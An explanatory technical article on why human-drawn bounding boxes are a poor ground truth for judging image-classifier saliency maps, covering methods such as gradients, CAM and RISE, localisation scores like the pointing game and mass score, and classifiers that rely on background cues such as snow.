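# Human-drawn bounding boxes as ground truth for saliency maps, and the problem of classifiers that rely on snow, water and other surroundings

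## Saliency maps, bounding boxes and shortcuts

An image classifier gives a photograph a score for each of its labels, such as "wolf" or "husky". A saliency map is an image-sized grid of numbers that estimates how much each pixel mattered to the score for one label. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the photograph. A saliency method, or attribution method, produces the map. To test a method, researchers often compare its maps with bounding boxes, the upright rectangles that annotators draw tightly around the visible parts of an object. Maps score well if they fall inside the box and badly if they fall outside it, which assumes that the classifier used the object.

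Two classifiers can both label a photograph of a wolf in snow "wolf" for different reasons. One relies on the animal and gives the same label if the snow is replaced with grass, while the other relies on the snow and gives the same label if the wolf is painted out. A correct saliency map for the first classifier is bright on the wolf and dark elsewhere. A correct map for the second is bright on the snow and dark on the wolf, which looks like a malfunction to anyone who expects a wolf detector to depend on wolves.

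A box drawn around the wolf is the same for both classifiers, since it depends only on the photograph and the person drawing. Judged against that box, the animal classifier's correct map passes and the snow classifier's correct map fails. A method that highlighted the most prominent animal in any picture, without using the classifier, would pass in both cases.

### How saliency methods work

The oldest of the common methods uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier so simple that it hardly needs explaining. If the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, then the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

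$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass through the network yields all of these weights. The map keeps their absolute values and, for a colour image, only the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel. The result measures sensitivity, meaning which pixels would need the least change to move the score the most. A patch of snow can be decisive and still have a small gradient if the score has levelled off, so that a little more or less snow makes no difference. Raw gradient maps are also noisy. *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for computer vision (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), describes two well-known ways to address these problems. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients accumulates the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

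Class activation mapping (CAM) works with the network's internal features instead of its pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern; write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of grid $k$ at position $(x,y)$. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that pool each grid into a single number and then take a weighted sum of those numbers as the class score. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

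$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),$$

so the score splits exactly into one contribution per position, and $M_c$ is the map. The exactness holds only on the coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in their version of the GoogLeNet network. CAM stretches this grid to the size of the photograph, and each cell summarises a much larger patch of the image than the one it ends up covering, so a bright cell over the wolf's back may owe something to the snow beside it. CAM also needs that particular architecture. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from standard networks and retrain them, in most cases at a cost of one or two percentage points of classification accuracy. Grad-CAM, which Nguyen and colleagues credit to Selvaraju and colleagues, lifts the restriction by computing the weights from gradients, and it runs on most convolutional networks as they stand. For vision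 transformers, a newer architecture without convolutional grids, the same survey describes methods that combine the network's attention weights with gradients.

Masking methods hide parts of an image and record how the classifier's output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches blanked out, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the score from the patches left visible. The weights of that linear model form the map. LIME's inventors demonstrated it on a wolf-or-husky classifier that they had deliberately trained to rely on snow. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) multiplies the image by thousands of random soft-edged masks, then averages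 the masks, weighting each by the score the classifier gave to the masked image. Neither method needs access to the network's insides, but both need many runs of the classifier. A half-blanked photograph also resembles nothing in the training data, so a falling score may reflect the strangeness of the blanks as well as the loss of what they hide.

### What the annotators drew

Bounding boxes are older than any of these methods and were made for a different purpose. The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2005, required programs to name and locate the objects in photographs. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues recount in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that the organisers of the 2007 edition gathered the annotators at the University of Leeds for an annotation "party", went through written guidelines with them and checked their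 work afterwards. Annotators had to draw each box around the visible extent of the object. The labelling guidelines of CAM2, a camera project unrelated to class activation mapping, take most of their text from the VOC2007 guidelines and specify that annotators leave hidden parts out of the box and skip any object of which less than 10 to 20 per cent is visible.

Everingham and colleagues call the upright bounding box a compromise. It fits a bus seen from the side, but when the object is a chair, a person with outstretched arms or an aeroplane taking off, much of the box holds something else. Boxes are quick to draw, yet annotating the 2008 edition of their dataset still took around 700 person hours.

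ImageNet, the collection behind most image classifiers of the 2010s, was far too large to annotate at a single gathering. Su, Deng and Fei-Fei (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, split the work among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One worker drew a box around one instance of the named object, under the rule "Include all visible part and draw as tightly as possible". A second accepted or rejected the box, and a third checked whether any instance still lacked one. In a trial on 2,000 images, the checkers rejected well over a third of the drawings, and 99.2 per cent of the accepted boxes were visibly tight. The median time was 25.5 seconds for drawing and 42.4 seconds with both checks included (the mean was 88.0, because some workers took very long). Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale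 Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 593,173 boxes on the training images of the 2012 to 2014 competitions. Every validation and test image also had boxes.

Annotators spend most of that time positioning the box. The corner of a tight box usually lies on empty background, so they have to guess where it belongs and then adjust the sides. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues instead asked people to click on the object's topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost points, which took 7 seconds and gave boxes as good as those drawn the old way. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that 90 per cent of the boxes in Open Images, a later and larger collection, were drawn this way, at an average of 7.4 seconds per box.

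In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) had workers trace the outline of each object, which is more laborious than drawing a box. Tracing took more than 22 worker hours per thousand outlines, or about 79 seconds each. They then computed tight boxes from the outlines for their detection experiments. One of their illustrations shows how imprecise a box can be, since most of the pixels inside a tight box around a sprawling figure lie outside the figure. A box around the wolf likewise includes the snow between its legs.

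The boxes were collected to train object detectors, programs that learn from boxes and output boxes. Su and colleagues justify their two requirements by the needs of this training. Tight boxes align the examples for the learning algorithm, and complete coverage lets it treat everything outside the boxes as certainly not the object. They did not ask the workers which part of the picture identified the wolf, and the procedure included no classifier whose evidence a worker could have marked.

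### From finding objects to judging maps

In 2011 the ImageNet competition added a task between classification and detection, in which a program had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around one instance of it. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the organisers used the box to test whether algorithms had learned the look of the object itself "rather than its image context". A program that recognised wolves only by the snow around them would presumably struggle to draw a box around the wolf.

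Saliency maps entered the competition two years later. Simonyan and colleagues defined their map as a ranking of pixels by influence on the score, and wrote of the top-ranked ones: "One can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location in the image." They tested that expectation only through localisation itself. To get a box, they took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30 per cent as background, used a colour-based segmentation program to fill in the rest, and boxed the largest connected piece. They filled in the rest because, as they noted, the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The entry's top-5 error was 46.4 per cent, the share of test images for which none of its five guesses had both the right label and a good enough box. The winner, whose system had trained on boxes, reached 29.9 per cent. The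 saliency entry's result was respectable for a network trained without boxes, and better than the 50.0 per cent error of the team's own entry the year before, which had used boxes and older techniques.

CAM did better still. Zhou and colleagues kept the area where the map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum and boxed the largest connected piece. Their best entry had a top-5 error of 37.1 per cent, against 34.2 per cent for AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes. With the plain procedure, the network used for that entry had an error of 42.9 per cent. The 5.8-point improvement came from submitting a mixture of tight and loose boxes cut from the same maps, a rule the team adopted because it helped on the validation images.

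All of this is a sound way to find objects without paying annotators, and the box is the right measure for that purpose. But Zhou and colleagues also describe a class activation map as showing the regions a network uses to identify a class, and their quantitative evidence that the technique works as expected is its localisation results. Locating an object is different from showing which regions the network used. In their own examples, the map highlights the head of a briard, a dog breed, and the plates of a barbell. A box around the whole dog counts the body as part of the right answer, whether or not the network used it. The competition's organisers would have attributed a misplaced box to a recognition program that had learned context, but someone grading saliency methods by the same number attributes the error to the map.

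### Context, shortcuts and plausible maps

Context is everything in the image outside the labelled object, whether or not it is a sound clue to the label. A road, for example, is fair evidence for a car, and people use such clues all the time. Lin and colleagues remark that many objects are so small or ambiguous that people can recognise them only from their surroundings. An annotator may therefore recognise a grey smudge as a cup because it stands on a kitchen table, and then draw a box that leaves out the table. The VOC organisers marked objects that could be recognised only from context as "difficult", along with objects that were tiny or badly lit, and excluded them from the scoring.

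A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. A classifier can identify horses by a photographer's watermark in the corner of many horse pictures, but only while the test pictures come from the same archive. Snow is a less clear-cut example because it appears with wolves in many photo collections and perhaps in some landscapes too, but it can mislead the classifier when a husky is photographed in snow. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on where the classifier will be used, which a bounding box doesn't show. The box doesn't separate good cues from bad ones either, since a road that helps identify a car lies outside the car's box, and a watermark may well fall inside a box.

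Everingham and colleagues found this problem in entries to the 2007 competition, long before deep networks became standard. The images that the classifiers ranked highest for "chair" included no close-ups of a single chair, although the dataset had some. The highest-ranked images without chairs were indoor scenes where one would expect them, and accuracy was very poor on pictures that a chair dominated. The organisers concluded that the classifiers were probably learning to recognise the rooms. They did not call this simply a fault, since many researchers were deliberately using context, but they noted that such a classifier fails when an object appears outside its usual surroundings.

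Faithfulness is how well a saliency map shows what the classifier used, and plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would expect to matter. For the animal classifier, a map that highlights the wolf is both faithful and plausible. For the snow classifier, a faithful map is implausible because it highlights the snow. A map that highlights the wolf would be plausible, but it would hide the defect that someone inspecting the classifier would most want to find. A box drawn around the wolf marks where a person thinks the wolf is, so agreement with the box is primarily a measure of plausibility. It can stand in for faithfulness only where there is separate reason to think that the classifier used the animal.

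In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues put fidelity, their word for faithfulness, first among the field's open problems and warned against explanations that are merely plausible. They cite a check by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. Many of the methods still produced much the same heatmap, even though the randomized network had learned nothing about wolves or snow.

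## How a saliency map is scored against a box

Four common scores measure how well a saliency map matches a box. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest point lies in the box. The mass score is the share of the map's total saliency that lies in the box. The top-$n$ share is the fraction of the map's $n$ brightest pixels that lie in the box, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box. For intersection over union (IoU), the researcher marks every pixel above a threshold, then divides the overlap between the marked area and the box by the total area the two cover. These scores often disagree, and a saliency method can rank first on one and close to last on another.

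### One map and four scores

Take a photograph of a wolf in snow that is only 10 by 10 cells, with a 30-cell box around the wolf. A saliency map puts 6 on each of 10 cells inside the box, 1 on each of 40 snow cells outside it, and 0 everywhere else. Write $M(p)$ for the map's value at cell $p$ and $B$ for the set of $n$ cells in the box. In the pointing game the map scores a hit if

$$\arg\max_p M(p) \in B,$$

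and a miss otherwise. All ten of the highest cells are in the box, so this map scores a hit. Over a whole dataset the accuracy is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses, which researchers usually compute for each category and then average.

When several points tied for the highest value in a saliency map, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, averaged their positions. Under that rule, a map with the same value everywhere points at the centre of the image, which is often inside the box.

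The mass score uses the whole map instead of one point:

$$\text{mass score} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} M(p)}{\sum_{p} M(p)},$$

where only positive values count. Here the box holds 60 out of a total of 100, so the score is 0.60. A uniform map would score 0.30, because the box covers 30 per cent of the image. A mass score is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the box. A score of 0.60 is twice the uniform value here, but in a close-up whose box filled 70 per cent of the frame it would be worse than uniform.

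For the top-$n$ share, let $T_n$ be the set of the $n$ highest cells:

$$\text{top-}n\text{ share} = \frac{|T_n \cap B|}{n}.$$

The 30 highest cells are the ten in the box and 20 of the snow cells, so the top-30 share is 10/30. This share depends only on the order of the cells. If each snow cell had a value of 0.01 instead of 1, the mass score would rise to 0.99, but the top-30 share would still be 10/30 because 0.01 ranks above 0.

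IoU depends on the threshold $\tau$:

$$R_\tau = \{p : M(p) \ge \tau\}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|R_\tau \cap B|}{|R_\tau \cup B|}.$$

At a threshold of half the maximum, the marked region is ten cells, all inside the box, and the IoU is 10/30. If every non-zero cell counts, the marked region grows to 50 cells, the marked region and the box together cover 70, and the IoU drops to 10/70. At 20 per cent of the maximum, the cut-off that Zhou and colleagues used for CAM, the threshold is 1.2, which excludes the snow. At 15 per cent it is 0.9, which adds all 40 snow cells at once. A uniform map marks the entire image at any of these thresholds and has an IoU of 0.30, so at 15 per cent it scores higher than a map that places most of its mass on the wolf.

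In many papers, researchers add a step before computing the IoU. They draw a box around the largest connected piece of the marked area, then compare that box with the annotator's. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes this usual routine, which Zhou and colleagues followed.

If the wolf classifier takes 40 per cent of its evidence from the snow, a perfectly faithful map should get a mass score of 0.60. A saliency method that moved that 40 per cent onto the wolf would score 1.00, even though its map would be wrong.

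### The pointing game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game to test how well its saliency method, excitation backprop, picks out one named object in a crowded scene. The method starts with a probability of 1 at the output for one label and passes it down through the network. Each neuron divides the probability it receives among the neurons below that excite it, in proportion to their activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. The contrastive version also computes a map for the opposite label ("non-elephant" for "elephant"), subtracts it from the first map, and keeps only the positive values.

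Zhang and colleagues tested saliency methods on the 4,952 images of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set (VOC07) and the 40,137 images of the COCO validation set. The reference regions were boxes for VOC07 and traced outlines for COCO. They took three networks that others had trained on ImageNet and retrained only the output layer on each dataset. For every category present in an image, they gave the saliency method the correct label and checked whether the highest point of the resulting map fell on any annotated instance of that category.

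Every reference region was widened by 15 pixels on each side to be fair to CAM, whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. This margin helps small objects most. A 100 by 100 pixel region grows to 130 by 130, about 1.7 times its original area, while a 20 by 20 region grows to 50 by 50, more than six times its original area. A map that peaks on the snow just beside a distant wolf therefore scores a hit.

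Zhang and colleagues called the pointing game trivial for images with one large, dominant object, so they also reported results on a difficult subset. In these images, the boxes or outlines of the target category covered less than a quarter of the picture, and at least one other category was present. Their baseline always points at the centre of the image. Each table cell gives the mean accuracy in per cent, first on all images and then on the difficult subset.

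| Dataset and network | Centre of the image | Gradient | Deconvolution | Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | CAM | Excitation backprop | Contrastive excitation backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, CNN-S | 69.5 / 42.6 | 78.6 / 59.8 | 73.1 / 45.9 | 68.1 / 41.3 | – | 73.7 / 52.9 | 78.7 / 61.7 |
| VOC07, VGG16 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 75.5 / 52.8 | – | – | 76.9 / 55.1 | 80.0 / 66.8 |
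| VOC07, GoogleNet | 69.5 / 42.6 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 72.8 / 50.2 | 80.8 / 61.9 | 79.3 / 60.4 | 85.1 / 72.3 |
| COCO, CNN-S | 27.7 / 19.4 | 38.7 / 30.1 | 36.4 / 28.4 | 32.5 / 24.0 | – | 35.0 / 27.7 | 43.0 / 37.0 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 37.1 / 30.7 | 38.6 / 30.8 | – | – | 39.5 / 32.5 | 49.6 / 44.2 |
| COCO, GoogleNet | 27.7 / 19.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 35.7 / 27.9 | 40.2 / 32.7 | 41.6 / 35.0 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

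(The gaps have practical causes. CAM works with GoogleNet but not with the other two networks, and LRP, which redistributes the class score backwards through the network, would have taken over 950 hours for VGG16 on COCO.)

The contrastive version scores highest in every row. With GoogleNet, it leads the next method by about ten points on the difficult subsets. The baseline uses neither the network nor the picture, yet it scores 69.5 per cent on VOC07, slightly better than LRP with the CNN-S network. On COCO the baseline falls to 27.7 per cent. COCO's scenes are more crowded, and its objects are marked with traced outlines, which leave out the empty corners that a box includes. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

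Fong and Vedaldi's findings partly explain the baseline. In 8,000 COCO training images, they found that the horizontal positions of object centres peaked sharply in the middle of the frame. The curve they fitted to object sizes has a median of roughly 1,800 pixels, less than 4 per cent of their 224 by 224 images. With objects that small, details of the procedure can affect the score. When they ran the pointing game on about half of the COCO validation images, their scores differed slightly from those of Zhang and colleagues. They traced the difference to having resized the images to squares, and confirmed it by running the original code on resized images.

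Zhang and colleagues also printed two maps as typical failures. For the label "sink" the map focused on the faucet, and for "skis" it focused on the ski poles. They suggested that faucets often appear with sinks, and ski poles with skis, so the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the companion object. If this account of the network is right, it had learned to recognise sinks partly by their faucets and skis partly by their poles. The maps correctly showed this, but the pointing game would count them as misses for the saliency method.

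Zhang and colleagues interpret a similar map in the opposite way at the start of the same paper. The classifier had been trained on web images to recognize about 18,000 tags, and its map for "father" concentrated mostly on the child in the picture. They took this as a discovery about the classifier, which may depend strongly on the presence of a child when it applies the tag "father". If someone had drawn a box around the father, the pointing game would have counted this map as a miss too.

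They considered it an advantage that the game "does not account for the CNN model's classification accuracy", since this leaves only the spatial selectivity of the maps to compare. The table suggests that the network still affects the score. On COCO the contrastive method scores 43.0 per cent with CNN-S and 53.8 with GoogleNet. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), which also used the pointing game, warns that a method can do no better at it than the underlying classifier allows. If a network has never learned what a toaster looks like, a saliency method has no evidence from which to locate one. Some researchers therefore score only correct predictions. That removes the images in which the network had no evidence, but keeps those in which it got "wolf" right because of the snow.

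*Ablation Path Saliency* adds that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can show that the classifier uses an unexpected part of the image, such as the background. It still defends a limited use of the game. Existing methods reach high scores, so the classifiers presumably rely largely on the objects themselves, and a new method that scores far lower probably has a defect. This argument is reasonable for ordinary photographs and classifiers, but it assumes that the high-scoring methods respond to the classifier at all. It also doesn't help explain an individual miss, which could be the fault of either the map or the classifier.

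### Thresholds

The contrastive method lost its lead when maps were scored by IoU instead of the pointing game. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew boxes from their maps for about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, again supplying the correct label, and counted an error whenever the IoU with the annotator's box was below 0.5. The contrastive method had an error of 57.0 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for plain excitation backprop, which it had beaten in every row of the pointing game results. Gradient maps had 41.6 and CAM 48.1, and only LRP, at 57.8, did worse than the contrastive method. They explain that contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. A bright spot on the wolf's face is enough for the pointing game, but a box drawn around it is much smaller than the annotator's box around the whole animal.

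The experiment set the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean value, using the multiple that worked best for each method on a separate set of images. The best multiple was 5.0 for gradient maps, 1.0 for CAM and 0 for the contrastive method, so no single multiple would have suited all three. This is fair to the methods, but it means each method's threshold was fitted to human-drawn boxes before the method was scored.

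Even the type of threshold affects the score. Fong and Vedaldi tried three on the maps from their own masking method. Thresholding at a fixed value gave an error of 48.4 per cent, keeping the brightest pixels that together hold 90 per cent of the map's total gave 46.1 per cent, and thresholding at the mean gave 46.0 per cent.

One variant of the pointing game uses a threshold. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) reports that earlier researchers had found the original game too forgiving and had extended it to all relevant points. Every pixel above the threshold counts as a hit if it is inside the box and a miss if it is outside. The threshold is set so that the pixels above it hold a chosen share of the map's total. On the 10 by 10 wolf map, the 10 brightest cells hold 60 per cent of the total and all lie in the box, so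 the accuracy at that share is 10/10. At 100 per cent the snow cells also count, and the accuracy falls to 10/50. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes a stricter rule under the same name, in which the whole marked area has to lie inside the box. By that rule the wolf map passes at 60 per cent and fails at anything higher. The method proposed in the 2019 paper had the best accuracy only when the chosen pixels held at least 67 per cent of the total.

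### Extreme pixels and large boxes

The mass score is the share of a saliency map's total value, or "energy", that falls inside the box, so it needs no threshold. *Score-CAM* (2019), which proposed a variant of CAM, introduced it as the "energy-based pointing game". Even a uniform map scores well when the box is large, so the evaluation left out images in which the object occupied more than half the picture. It also left out images with more than one box for the target class. Score-CAM's maps placed more than 60 per cent of their energy in the box, whereas a uniform map would have placed at most half there. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that outlines would be more accurate than boxes but leaves them to future work.

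Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, considered the mass score and rejected it. Their saliency method adds as much noise as possible to a network's internal features while the network can still recognise the class. Regions that must stay free of noise get a high value, measured in bits. When they compared this method with others by mass score, the basic gradient map scored best on ResNet-50. They attributed this to a few pixels with extreme values dominating the sum.

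In the small example, if one of the ten wolf cells had a value of 600 instead of 6, the mass score would rise from 0.60 to 0.94. If one of the snow cells had a value of 600 instead of 1, the score would fall to 0.09. The top-30 share would be 10/30 in both cases.

Schulz and colleagues therefore used the top-$n$ share. Since a box can also hold irrelevant areas, they kept only the 11,849 ImageNet validation images whose box covered less than 33 per cent of the picture. This limit also keeps the chance level low. A random map's expected share equals the fraction of the image that the box covers, and random maps scored 0.167, so the average box must have covered about a sixth of the picture. Including close-ups would have raised every method's score and made the differences between methods harder to see.

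On ResNet-50, the new method had a top-$n$ share of 0.620, followed by Guided Grad-CAM at 0.468, Grad-CAM at 0.465 and SmoothGrad at 0.439. The basic gradient map, which had the highest mass score, had a top-$n$ share of 0.259, lower than every method except the random one. A separate test on the same network blanks out parts of the image and records the effect on the prediction. The gradient map was also barely better than random on this test, so the top-$n$ share looks like a better guide than the mass score in this case.

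The score also has weaknesses. To reach 1.0, a map must rank every pixel inside the box, including the patches of snow in the corners of the wolf's box, above every pixel outside. A faithful map of a classifier that needs only the wolf's face cannot be expected to do that. The score also does not catch methods that are insensitive to the classifier. On the VGG-16 network, a version of LRP came second with 0.441, ahead of every other older method. But when Schulz and colleagues ran Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights check on it, its maps stayed similar even with a large portion of the weights randomized. They concluded that LRP does not explain the network's prediction faithfully.

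They had anticipated the difficulty in their introduction, writing that no ground truth exists for saliency maps. If a map of a locomotive picture highlights the tracks, the network may have used the tracks, or the map may be inaccurate. They present the box score as a measure of how well a method finds "the object of interest", which is a narrower claim than saying it measures faithfulness.

### What researchers use the scores for now

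Localisation scores are still standard. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, says that the pointing game is widely adopted and that recent studies frequently use the mass score to compare methods. A box is a somewhat better ground truth for a detector than for a classifier, although a detector can also use the surroundings to decide what a box contains.

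Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, measure localisation separately from faithfulness. Their method searches for the image regions that most raise a detector's confidence. Their main claim is that it retains over 95 per cent of the faithfulness of a slower search with about 20 per cent of the computation, and they test this by revealing and hiding parts of the image. They report the pointing game and the mass score under a separate heading, as measures of how well the maps align with the annotated objects.

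On COCO objects that the detector Grounding DINO had found correctly, those two scores rank three of the methods in opposite orders. In the pointing game, PhaseWin scored 0.99, D-RISE (a version of RISE for detectors) 0.95 and ODAM 0.54. By mass, ODAM scored 0.20, D-RISE 0.19 and PhaseWin 0.16. In *G-CAME* (2023), D-RISE had 86 per cent of its highest points in the box but only 18.4 per cent of its mass. This is probably because D-RISE averages random masks, which leaves nearly every pixel with some positive value, and these small values add up over a large background. *G-CAME* says its own method, which had 98 per cent of its highest points and more than 65 per cent of its mass in the box, drastically reduces this noise. That is a real improvement if the background values are noise, but a high mass score doesn't establish that they are.

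In October 2026 the centre of the image was still a strong competitor. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, propose a saliency method for VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers, and claim competitive faithfulness and localisation. For the spatial part of the localisation test they used 300 clips of people handling things, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. They computed the pointing game, the mass score, and the IoU between the boxes and the brightest 25 per cent of each map. These are the results for the middle-sized network:

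| Method | Pointing game | IoU, brightest 25% | Mass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the frame | 0.70 | 0.32 | – |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

MambaLRP scores highest on pointing and IoU, and READ scores highest on mass, for all three sizes of the network. A fixed map that highlights the image centre matches or beats two of the four methods on pointing, and scores almost as well as READ on IoU. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute this to annotated objects tending to appear near the middle, and give it as a reason to evaluate faithfulness as well as localisation.

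The random map's mass score of 0.49 also means that the boxes covered about half of the frame. A map that marks 25 per cent of the frame can therefore reach an IoU of only about 0.5, even if the marked area falls entirely inside the boxes, so MambaLRP's 0.35 is closer to the maximum than it looks. The mass scores look high partly because the boxes are large, and READ's 0.86 is less than twice the random value.

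All of these studies hold the classifier fixed and grade the saliency methods. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, instead use the maps to grade classifiers. They trained two versions of a vision transformer to identify 200 bird species. One learned from labels throughout, while the other first learned to generate captions that described the bird but not its background. Their final accuracies were similar, at 85.7 and 84.7 per cent. Kibria and Lafond then measured the background fraction, which is one minus the mass score, using the bird's outline as the reference region instead of a box. With a gradient-based saliency method, it was 0.685 for the first version and 0.614 for the second. With attention rollout, which combines the network's attention weights without regard to any particular label, it was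 0.612 and 0.564. Photographs of cats and dogs gave differences in the same direction. Kibria and Lafond conclude that training on captions makes the network less reliant on the background.

An outline is a suitable reference for measuring how much saliency falls on the bird, and using it doesn't require assuming that all of the saliency should fall there. But inferring what a network relies on from its saliency maps requires the maps to be faithful. Attention rollout gives the same map whichever species the network names, so it can't show what the choice of species depended on. A lower background fraction may also simply reflect a more concentrated map, since a completely diffuse map has a background fraction equal to the background's share of the picture. Kibria and Lafond describe the caption-trained network's maps as more concentrated. With a larger network and attention rollout, the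 difference in background fraction nearly disappeared (0.687 against 0.680). When they masked the regions that each map rated highest, the caption-trained network lost confidence faster. That supports the view that its maps mark evidence it needs, but directly testing its reliance on the background would require changing what is behind the bird and checking whether the network still names the same species.

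## Why a box does not show what the classifier used

A localisation score depends on which part of the photograph the classifier used, how well the saliency method showed that part, and where the annotator decided the object ends. Any of the three may be the reason for a low score. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) describes part of this difficulty: when a map gives high values to irrelevant areas, it is hard to tell whether the method is poor or the model is flawed.

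Whether a map counts as a hit also depends on what the annotators treat as part of the object. Zhang and colleagues counted the sink map that peaked on the faucet as a failure, but it would have been a hit if the annotators had included the faucet as part of the sink.

### Four combinations of classifier and map

Even if the box around the wolf is perfect, the classifier may have used the wolf or the snow, and the saliency map may or may not show what it used.

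| | The map shows what the classifier used | The map does not |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier used the wolf | Bright on the wolf: passes | Bright on the snow: fails |
| The classifier used the snow | Bright on the snow: fails | Bright on the wolf: passes |

Scoring a heatmap against the box gives the right result only in the top row, and the score does not show which row applies. A researcher comparing saliency methods will mark down the method that correctly found the snow, and a developer checking the classifier may trust a heatmap that does not show its fault. The developer's mistake is probably more serious, because the classifier then goes into use.

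Real cases are more complicated than the table. If the classifier relied on the wolf's ears and the map highlights its tail, the map is wrong but still passes, because the tail is inside the box. A map that highlights a tree when the classifier relied on the snow fails, but only because the tree is outside the box. Many classifiers use both the animal and the snow.

### How a ranking can reverse

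A small calculation shows what this does to comparisons between methods. Let $q$ be the share of test images in which the classifier's evidence lies outside the box. Suppose that a method's highest point lands in the box with probability $a$ when the evidence is inside it, and with probability $b$ when the evidence is outside. Its expected accuracy in the pointing game is

$$S = a(1-q) + bq = a - (a-b)\,q.$$

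Take a faithful but imperfect method with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. It scores $0.9 - 0.8q$. Now take a method that ignores the classifier and merely outlines the most prominent object, with a hit rate of 0.8 wherever the evidence is. The outliner scores higher as soon as

$$0.8 > 0.9 - 0.8q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > 0.125.$$

With these hypothetical numbers, 125 images in a thousand are enough to lower the faithful method's score to that of a method that uses no information about the network. At $q = 0.25$, the faithful method scores 0.70, which is 0.10 lower than the other method.

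The penalty is $(a-b)q$. The difference $a-b$ measures how strongly a map responds to the location of the evidence, which is what we want from a saliency method. The outliner has $a-b = 0$, so its penalty is zero.

The formula also shows why a single score is hard to interpret. A result of 0.70 could come from the faithful method on a classifier that uses the background in a quarter of the images. It could equally come from a clumsy method that finds the object 70 per cent of the time on a classifier that always uses the object. Telling these apart requires a separate estimate of $q$, which researchers have tried to get by editing the backgrounds of photographs.

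### The car on the road

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced a random-masking method, argues that comparing a saliency map with human annotations cannot show whether the map has found the true cause of a decision, because a classifier may, for instance, recognise cows by the grass behind them. Its main example is a photograph of a car on a road. If the network classified the image as a car partly because of the road, a good map should highlight the road, but scoring the map against a box around the car penalises it for doing so.

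In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a ResNet50 network detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data had too few black sheep. No annotator would draw a cow box in that picture, so there is nothing to score the map against, even though developers most need explanations for wrong answers.

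They offered two tests that need no annotations. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the whole photograph and record the probability of the class it ranks highest.
2. Set the most salient pixels to a constant value, such as black, and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the saliency ranking until no pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

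A small area is good because it means the probability collapsed early. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels in order of saliency, so a large area is good. For the snow classifier, a map that ranks the snow first does better at deletion than one that ranks the animal first, because the probability of "wolf" falls as soon as the snow is removed but stays high while the animal is removed.

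The result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues found that if they inserted pixels on a plain canvas and the first region was oval, the classifier might label it a balloon. A blurred canvas reduced this problem and also raised every method's score. When deleting pixels, they still replaced them with constant values, because a good classifier can identify the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

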